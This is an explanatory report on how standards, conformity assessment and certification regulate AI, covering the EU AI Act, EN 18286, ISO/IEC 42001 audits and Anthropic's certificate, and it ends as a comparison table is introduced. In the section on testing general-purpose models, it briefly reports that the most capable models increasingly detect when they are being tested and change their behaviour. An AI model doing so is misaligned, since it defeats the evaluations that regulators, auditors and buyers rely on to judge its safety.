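# Certification and technical standards as tools for regulating AI safety

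## What standards, validation and certification are

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods for a product, a process or an organisation. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets such requirements. Industry and governments have relied on both for over a century, for products such as steam boilers and electrical goods. Governments now apply them to artificial intelligence, asking developers to show that a system is safe by following standards, passing tests and obtaining certificates or audit reports. Outsiders find it hard to judge what these documents are worth, partly because people use "tested", "validated", "compliant" and "certified" in everyday speech as if they meant nearly the same thing.

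To see how standards, validation and certification differ, suppose a company sells software in Europe that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer. The most important law for the company is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

### From legal duty to certificate

The company's duties depend on the purpose of its software. Annex III of the Act, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, lists as high-risk any AI system meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission explains in its *Employment* guidance that these systems are listed because they may continue old patterns of discrimination. The Act makes exceptions for some listed systems, but the Commission reasons that a tool that matches candidates with vacancies does not qualify, because its recommendations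 directly affect which candidates employers see.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and follow-up after sale. These duties will apply to providers of hiring tools from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

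Standards exist to supply the technical detail that legal duties leave out. If an AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, an engineer needs to know what it must be accurate at, on whose applications, and how accurate it must be. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written by standards bodies at the European Commission's request, that gives technical content to an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the standards in a joint committee. Commission officials attend as observers and later review the finished text against the Act. Only one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, had taken legal effect by late October 2026.

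Someone then has to turn the standard into a test. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the path from law to certification into five layers: law, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. It uses fairness as an example. Legislators require AI to be fair, and standards bodies spell out what fairness involves and how to assess it. Researchers supply the metrics and software, and an auditor certifies the result. Agarwal and Nene see a problem in the middle layers, because a law may require a fairness assessment without naming any method, benchmark or tool. For the hiring software, one assessor might compare the shares of men and women whom the software shortlists, while another might compare how often it rejects qualified men and qualified women. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same product without either making a mistake.

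These assessors carry out conformity assessment, the general name for any procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets requirements. BSI, the British standards body, lists testing, inspection, validation, verification, certification and accreditation as functions of conformity assessment, and distinguishes first, second and third parties who may carry them out. The first party is the maker, who issues a self-declaration. The second party is the buyer, such as an employer that tries the software on last year's applications before signing a contract. The third party is independent of both, and only a third party can provide certification in the strict sense. Under EU product law, the third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial.

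Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring software use a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, in the edition by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three checks that the provider makes itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that the software's design and development match that documentation. The provider then issues its own declaration instead of receiving a certificate, and keeps a file that the authorities may ask to see.

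Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, can be subject to stricter rules. Their providers must go to a notified body if no harmonised standard or substitute specification exists, or if they have applied the standard only in part. The Commission may later extend these rules to hiring tools, after weighing how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. In New York City, Local Law 144 already bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within one year of its use, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). The same hiring software can therefore need an outside audit in New York but not in Paris, although the New York audit covers only bias.

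### What a standard can require

A product standard sets requirements for the thing on sale, while a management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The best-known management system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A company can be certified to it even if one of its products performs badly. Certification also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission requested a new standard because it considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

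Some documents standardise only how to measure a system. Agarwal and Nene point to ISO/IEC TS 4213, on assessing the accuracy of systems that sort items into categories, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks. A common method lets two laboratories obtain comparable results, but someone else still has to decide what result is good enough.

Requirements can also apply either to process, such as examining the training data for bias, or to outcome, such as rejecting qualified women no more often than qualified men. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that knowing which steps a company took does not reveal what the system does to people. They compare AI with cars, where drivers rely on good practice at the factory, but also on tests that the car has passed and on somebody tracking incidents once the model is on the road.

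Process requirements still have some merit. Discrimination in hiring tends to show up late, and often only in records that the employer holds. A regulator can inspect procedures before any applicant is harmed, and sound procedures may catch failures that nobody has devised a test for. But the inspector is assuming that good procedures lead to good outcomes, which only measuring outcomes can confirm.

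Engineers also separate verification from validation. Verification is checking that a system's builders followed its specification. If the specification bars the hiring software from using dates of birth, an engineer can verify this by looking at what data goes in. Validation is checking that the system does what its intended use needs, under the conditions of that use. For the hiring software this means finding out whether the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job, among the applicants this particular employer attracts. Software can pass verification and fail validation. It may rank candidates by their resemblance to past recruits, exactly as its designers specified, and pass over the best person in the pile. (US audit laws add a complication, since there "verification" can also mean an outside check of a developer's safety claims.)

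### How law gives a voluntary standard force

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. In the EU, the usual incentive to do so is the presumption of conformity. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof from the company to the authority, which must then disprove conformity.

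The clause in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a quality management standard gives the hiring company no presumption about its software's accuracy. The company may also ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then make its own argument that it complies. Providers of biometric systems have a stronger reason to follow one, because those that apply the harmonised standards in full may choose internal control instead of an outside check by a notified body.

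Legislators can also write a standard into a statute, making it mandatory. If the statute names a dated edition, the law stays the same as the technology changes. If it refers to whatever edition is current, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament.

Governments also have influence as customers. Faveri and colleagues group procurement requirements with grants and tax policy under the "power of the purse". They note that most of the AI laws US states have passed deal with the public sector's own use of AI, and that many of these laws include new procurement requirements. If a city buys only certified hiring software, vendors that prefer to maintain a single version of their product may follow the standard for every customer.

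Liability rules and insurance encourage companies to follow standards by changing what harm could cost them. A legislature can give a company that followed a recognised standard a defence in court, or a presumption that it took reasonable care, which makes it harder for a rejected applicant to sue successfully. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, if a product has no certificate. Insurers pay claims, so they have a reason to check whether certified products cause fewer of them. Under a liability shield, the injured person bears much of the loss if the standard is weak, so the company has little reason to check.

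### The case for certification and the main worry

An employer comparing two hiring products cannot tell which is safer, because both vendors offer much the same assurances. Regulators have a similar problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain what follows using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a model named after bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally. A careful company then cannot charge extra to cover its safety team and testing, so less careful rivals can undercut it. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that fits this account. Of those who replied, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and consists of investors rather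 than buyers.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Plaintiffs and competitors can use what a company reveals about its product's weaknesses, while a rival that stays quiet avoids this risk. Readers also cannot verify voluntary disclosures. The main argument for certification is that an independent body could avoid both problems by examining confidential evidence and publishing only its verdict.

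This argument comes from advocates of certification, and it establishes the need for a reliable signal but not that any given certificate is one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all hiring tools are safe and that safe tools pass assessment 95% of the time. If unsafe tools pass 20% of the time, a certificate raises the probability that a tool is safe from 50% to about 83%. If unsafe tools pass 90% of the time, the probability rises only to about 51%. The certificate may look and cost the same in both cases, but its value depends heavily on how often unsafe tools fail the assessment, which a buyer cannot tell from the certificate.

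The main worry is that once sales depend on a certificate, companies have reason to pursue the certificate instead of the safety it is supposed to stand for. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see a related danger in legal minimums, because companies can aim for compliance and stop there. They compare this to social media companies, which pursued user engagement even though it was never a good measure of users' wellbeing. The hiring company might tune its software until men and women do equally well on the metric in the standard, without making it any fairer to older or disabled applicants. Standards bodies can try to prevent this by writing broader requirements, but these leave more to the assessor's discretion, which companies can also exploit. It is not obvious that any wording would avoid the problem.

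### Four questions to ask of a certificate

The value of a certificate depends on what the standard requires, how assessors test conformity, who does the testing and who pays for it, and what happens when the system changes. All four are reasonably easy to establish for a kettle but harder for an AI system.

Requirements for an AI system are hard to write because much of its behaviour comes from data. A kettle's designers know what each part is for and can set a limit for it. Hiring software instead learns its ranking rule from past applications, and may also pick up past recruiters' preferences, so an assessor has no written rule to compare with a specification. This is probably one reason why so many AI requirements concern data handling, documentation and oversight.

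General-purpose AI models are hard to test because they have so many possible uses. A laboratory can test a kettle because everyone knows what people do with kettles, but the kind of model behind a chatbot can write letters, write code and rank job applicants for an employer. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, as presented in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), address part of this problem. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be put to high-risk use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that most evaluations examine the model alone, without the staff, safeguards and setting around it, and that the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.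 Rare harms are also hard to measure statistically. Proving that driverless cars have a low accident rate, for example, takes an enormous number of miles.

The maker of a product commonly pays for its assessment, and the AI Act follows this practice. Under the European Commission text, a provider that needs a notified body may generally choose any of them. For certain systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires, but the provider still pays the notified body directly. A strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one, and researchers have measured how payment affects auditors' findings in other industries. Assessors of AI systems depend on the developer for more than the fee, because only the developer can give them access to the model and its training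 data, and its staff usually understand the system better than any outsider.

Change may be the hardest of the four. A certified kettle stays the same, but a software company may retrain its product every few weeks, or find that a supplier has replaced the underlying model. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Without some such exemption, routine learning could repeatedly trigger new assessments, but with it, the first assessment has to cover versions that do not yet exist. New York's rule instead requires a recent audit. Both approaches can miss a change in the system's surroundings, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues call drift. If an employer that has used the software to recruit accountants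 starts using it to recruit nurses, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the code is unchanged.

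## The EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

The hiring company in the example must put the CE marking on its software under the AI Act, even though it needs no outside assessor and receives no certificate. The same sign of conformity appears on toys and lifts, because the Act borrows this approach from EU product law. Since 1985, legislators have written only the "essential requirements" for many goods, standards bodies have supplied the technical detail, and manufacturers have declared that their products conform. For AI, most of the technical detail is more than a year late, and critics object to private committees deciding questions about people's rights.

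### From classification to CE marking

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk because of either its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Article 6(1) covers products. Software in a medical device, for example, is high-risk if it acts as a safety component and medical device law already requires third-party assessment of the device. A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, but nobody outside the company has to approve the judgement.

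The EU narrowed the product route in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus excludes components that serve only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It also removes machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

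Articles 9 to 15 set out the provider's duties for each high-risk system, covering risk management (9), data (10), technical documentation (11), logging (12), instructions for users (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Article 17 applies to the company as a whole and requires a quality management system with procedures for testing, handling modifications and reporting serious incidents. None of these articles specifies a minimum test score for compliance.

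The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the detailed standards, first in May 2023 and again in 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then to a formal vote of those national bodies. The Commission reviews the result against a checklist, which it described in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For instance, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible.

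If the review is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The provider then completes its conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. On hiring software, the marking is based only on the provider's own claim that the software complies. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the marking, but a buyer who does not know to look for it could easily miss the difference.

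### Who may assess themselves

Under Article 43, providers of most other Annex III systems, such as credit-scoring and exam-marking tools, may assess themselves, as the hiring company does. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body, and the Omnibus names three kinds: remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar for BSI's clients, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which BSI sells. This is incorrect for the hiring company.

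AI systems in regulated products follow the conformity assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission issues in their place, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Makers of biometric systems face a similar condition.

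No company can currently meet these conditions, because the only standard with legal effect covers a company's quality management system. The missing standards therefore push biometric and product companies towards notified bodies. The hiring company may assess itself whether or not any standard exists, but it has to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy means and judge whether it has achieved it.

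A notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, Naderi and colleagues explain, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. Internal control, in which the provider assesses its own compliance, has no equivalent step.

The EU also needs enough competent assessors. The Omnibus allows notified bodies already approved under product law, such as those for medical devices, to assess AI in these products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an earlier check covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes will specify which technologies each body may assess, with separate entries for systems that process text, images or audio, and another for emerging technologies,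 including AI agents. If the designating authorities apply the codes strictly, this should stop a body that knows only image analysis from assessing a chatbot.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should build the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a framework for any sector. Naderi and colleagues, who audit companies for BSI, divide its clauses into those about the organisation and those about each AI system.

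The organisational clauses are 4 to 7 and 10. Clause 4 requires the provider to define which AI systems its quality management system covers and to write a strategy for complying with the Act. Clause 5 makes senior management responsible, and clause 6 deals with planning. Clause 7 covers support, such as competent staff, controlled documents and communication with regulators. Clause 10 requires the provider to evaluate how well the quality management system performs and to improve it. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will already have much of this in place.

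Clauses 8 and 9 apply to each system from its conception to its retirement. Under Clause 8, which covers development, the provider writes requirements for the particular system, verifies and validates it, manages its data, and prepares technical documentation and instructions for use. The hiring company would need evidence about this piece of software, not just a general policy on testing. Clause 9 covers the period after sale, when the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

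EN 18286 also defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, defines it as satisfying the requirements of customers and other interested parties. An employer might be happy with software that quickly rejects 95% of job applications, but under EN 18286 the software's quality also depends on how it treats the rejected applicants.

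Companies without high-risk systems may also adopt EN 18286, but most of the legal requirements on which it bases its definition of quality do not apply to them. Naderi and colleagues warn that such a company's certified "quality" is close to an empty statement unless the company clearly declares how it has used the standard. High-risk providers do not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity, since the Act attaches it to following the standard.

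Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists which legal provisions each clause supports, and so defines how far the presumption of conformity extends. EN 18286 is meant to support Article 17. Naderi and colleagues add that it is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product, and that it does not replace sector-specific quality standards. An auditor could use it to check that the hiring company validated its software and kept the results, but the standard does not set the score the software should reach.

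One criterion in the Commission's own checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 therefore looks like an odd choice for the first standard, since it is largely about the company. It has to be, because Article 17 is too. As a result, the first AI Act standard to acquire legal force is probably the one least directly concerned with how a system behaves.

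### The standards still to come

Naderi and colleagues describe EN 18286 as a hub that more specific standards will connect to. The table lists these companion standards, with an example of what each would need to specify for the hiring software.

| Draft standard | Subject | Article | Example for hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Which harms to applicants the provider must look for |
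| prEN 18284 | Data governance | 10 | Whether past applications resemble those the software will rank |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | What a recruiter must be able to see and override |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | How to measure whether the rankings are right |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | How to protect the software from tampering |

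The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. All five standards were still drafts in July 2026, and none had legal effect by late October. JTC 21 is also working on a conformity assessment framework and on narrower standards for datasets, bias and computer vision, according to a presentation from its secretariat, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025).

If the drafts turn out well, they could supply much of what EN 18286 leaves open. But a standard that covers every kind of high-risk system can hardly set one accuracy threshold for both exam marking and face recognition. It can instead prescribe how to choose and justify a threshold, which leaves the most important decision to the provider. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

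### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission issued its first request before the Act was final and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They missed that deadline, and in its second request the Commission moved it to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if they had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice. The secretariat attributed the delay to the technical novelty of the work and the time it takes to reach consensus. It added that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

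In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, which was later than the Commission's deadline.

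Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the process led to heated debates among hundreds of experts from 35 countries over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith sees a tension between meeting the legal deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad support. The standards bodies replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

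This reply leaves out a risk of skipping the vote, which is that the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A consumer group could point out a serious flaw, and the first edition could still be published with it and go to the Commission for citation. The Commission's review would then be the main remaining chance to stop the flawed edition. EN 18286 seems to have avoided this risk, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that a formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026.

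Meanwhile, legislators postponed the high-risk duties to allow for the delay in standards. The Commission had proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards, but the Omnibus set fixed dates instead. Duties for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. In the EUR-Lex text, legislators cited the late standards and guidance, the slow appointment of national authorities, and the risk of much higher costs. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties had been due to apply.

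According to Digital Policy Alert, a Commission decision citing EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, about four months after the standard's approval. If the companion standards are approved at the end of 2026 and take equally long to be cited, the hiring company will have them in about April 2027, roughly eight months before its duties begin. Any further delay would use up much of the extra time that the Omnibus provided.

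The postponement will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment. This gives the company a reason not to redesign the software, even to make it fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' systems have no final deadline.

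### The dispute over who writes the rules

Standards committees have long settled technical matters such as the strength of a lift cable, but a standard on bias also involves value judgements. A committee that picks one fairness metric for hiring software chooses one view of equal treatment over others, and that choice affects people who have never heard of the committee. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer federation BEUC calls for proposed laws to be checked to ensure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

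In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards because the EU's Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

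CEN and CENELEC keep most of this confidential. Under their rules, experts may not share working documents outside the bodies involved, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Without a public list of experts' affiliations, it is hard to establish who dominates the committee. The complaint described large technology companies as overrepresented. The Commission replied with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey relies on self-reported data, and "independent" could describe a consultant with industry clients.

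Some groups outside big business do have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this work through grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade unions for their work on all standards. But only the national standards bodies can take part in the formal vote on a standard. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum told a 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee that civil society also faces financial barriers and unequal opportunities, especially at national level (EESC, 2026).

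The Commission defended industry's role on the grounds that companies have much of the necessary expertise and are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair objection to excluding these people, but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure, since engineers can name their employers and still take part.

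The Commission checks that a standard meets the law's requirements and leaves the technical content to the standards bodies. This division is reasonably clear for a lift cable, but less so for hiring software, where the choice of fairness metric is technical content and also determines how much protection applicants get. The Commission's check therefore depends on how willing officials are to reject a metric that satisfies the wording of the standardisation request but protects people poorly.

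Another complaint is that reading the standards costs money. National standards bodies sell European standards, so a rejected job applicant might have to pay to read the rules that the hiring company followed. Two non-profit groups brought the case *Public.Resource.Org* over standards mainly for toys. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but holds that they become part of EU law only when they are cited, which happened for EN 18286 in October 2026.

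In the Commission's view, that leaves drafts and minutes outside the ruling. The Commission also argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents about the drafting process. The Commission is right that a draft has no legal effect, but by the time a standard does, the committee has made its choices and the public has lost its best chance to influence them.

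The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, but these fell short of the rules Corporate Europe Observatory had sought.

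Critics and the standards bodies also disagree about the alternative. At the same 2026 hearing, Moledo del Río proposed that an accountable body with balanced representation should write standards that support EU policy, and cited the US Access Board as a model. The Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so for AI. *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) argues that such specifications should remain exceptional, because they can be less transparent and draw on a narrower range of experts. The point about expertise is reasonable, but the one about transparency is harder to accept because CEN and CENELEC keep their own minutes confidential.

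The European Commission has proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements and provisions on common specifications, but Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

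The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Providers of those models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. All must document their models and respect copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

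Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. These companies commit to writing a safety framework, testing each model against it and reporting the results to the Commission's AI Office. They must update the report if later changes undermine its conclusions. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. The developer therefore does much of the testing and makes the first judgement about whether the risks are acceptable.

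Following the code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard, because codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus confirms this and also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. Instead, the Commission publishes an assessment of whether the code covers the Act's duties. Neither that assessment nor a company's signature certifies a model, since the assessment concerns the text of the code and the signature is a promise to follow it. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, have the same legal duties and must show the Commission by other means that they meet them.

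## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management

The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management system standard for AI, in late 2023. An independent body can certify a company against it, whereas a developer that signs the code of practice receives no certificate, and neither does the hiring company when it declares that its software complies with the AI Act. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply for certification, from a bank with one chatbot to the developer of a frontier model.

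### Controls that the company selects

The main clauses follow the pattern of other ISO management standards. An organisation must decide which AI systems its management system covers, make senior managers responsible, assess risks, train staff, keep records, check its own performance and correct failings. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Vaidya (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, notes that most organisations have no adequate inventory of their AI systems, and that defining the scope often reveals more AI than they expected.

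Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for handling particular risks in areas such as data, suppliers and the testing of AI systems. A company does not have to adopt them all. It compares the list with its own risk assessment, chooses the controls it needs, and records the result in a statement of applicability, where it must justify including or leaving out each control.

Some exclusions are harmless, as when an employer that only uses bought-in hiring software leaves out controls on developing AI. But the company that makes the software could leave out a control on data quality if its risk assessment rated poor data as a low risk. An auditor can challenge that reasoning, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the audit partly relies on the company's own judgement. Two certified competitors may have quite different controls, and a buyer has to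 ask for the statement of applicability as well as the certificate to see which ones each company adopted.

Even when the company adopts a control, the standard does not set the result that the control must achieve. Manimbo (2026), in *Understanding ISO 42001*, acknowledges that the standard neither regulates AI outputs nor mandates specific technical approaches. Manimbo leads AI services at Schellman, an audit firm that certifies companies to the standard. The hiring company may need a procedure for testing its rankings, but it decides which test to run and what score is good enough.

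### How the audit runs

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, auditors review policies and other documents to judge whether the company is ready. This typically takes a day or two, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the company applies the controls it selected. At the hiring company, they might pick one software release and ask for the record of its bias test, but they would not normally repeat the test.

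Once the company has dealt with any serious failings, the certification body issues a certificate valid for three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. Between audits, the company must report major changes to its organisation or management system. A new model released under the same procedures does not necessarily count as a major change.

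When ISO/IEC 42001 was published, no standard dealt specifically with the competence of its auditors. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reported that BSI had warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of UK firms were offering AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and how companies manage them, and many of these services came from AI developers. BSI competes in this market and stood to gain from stricter entry rules, but its concern was reasonable because an auditor who knows only information security could easily accept a meaningless bias test.

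ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, their auditors must be competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI, and to deal with problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers meet these requirements. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a clause-by-clause form, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which also covers the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021. For example, a certifier must have an enforceable contract that covers all the client's sites within the scope of certification, and remain responsible for its own decisions. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, ran a pilot before it accredited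 BSI in November 2025 as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

The client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats this fee as a potential threat to impartiality and relies on safeguards against it. BSI states on its web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it will not provide both consultancy and certification to a client where the two may conflict. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes an independent committee that safeguards impartiality. Such rules can stop auditors from assessing their own advice, but they do not stop a company from picking the certifier it expects to be most lenient.

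### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of the first frontier developers to obtain the certificate. It announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement lists the main elements as policies for responsible development; testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended"; information for users; and defined roles and oversight. An Anthropic help page includes the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface other companies use to build on its models.

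The certificate therefore covers internal testing only as a procedure. Auditors can check that Anthropic tests its models as its policies require and acts on the results. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so the certificate does not cover model behaviour. The announcement names no certified model, gives no test results and does not mention any testing by Schellman. Anthropic describes the certificate as "independent validation", but Schellman validated the company's framework for managing risk rather than its models.

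Buyers who look up the certificate in a public registry learn even less. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company, the standard and a date, but no products or models. On the usual three-year cycle, the original certificate would run until about January 2028 and cover the management of models that did not exist when Schellman did its audit. Schellman also finished the audit before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

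Anthropic's certificate can also affect other companies' audits. If the hiring company builds its software on Claude, the controls on suppliers require it to manage the risks of using another company's model. Vaidya points out that model developers may not share enough information for a thorough evaluation. The hiring company may be tempted to put Anthropic's certificate on file instead of doing one. Its own certificate would then depend partly on Anthropic's, although neither auditor would have had to check how the model ranks job applicants.

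### Comparison with EN 18286

EN 18286, the European standard that carries a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, also concerns management. According to Naderi and colleagues, an auditor applying ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly, while an auditor applying EN 18286 checks whether the provider's quality management system keeps each AI system in line with the Act throughout its life. The table gives their comparison of the two standards against the requirements of Article 17.

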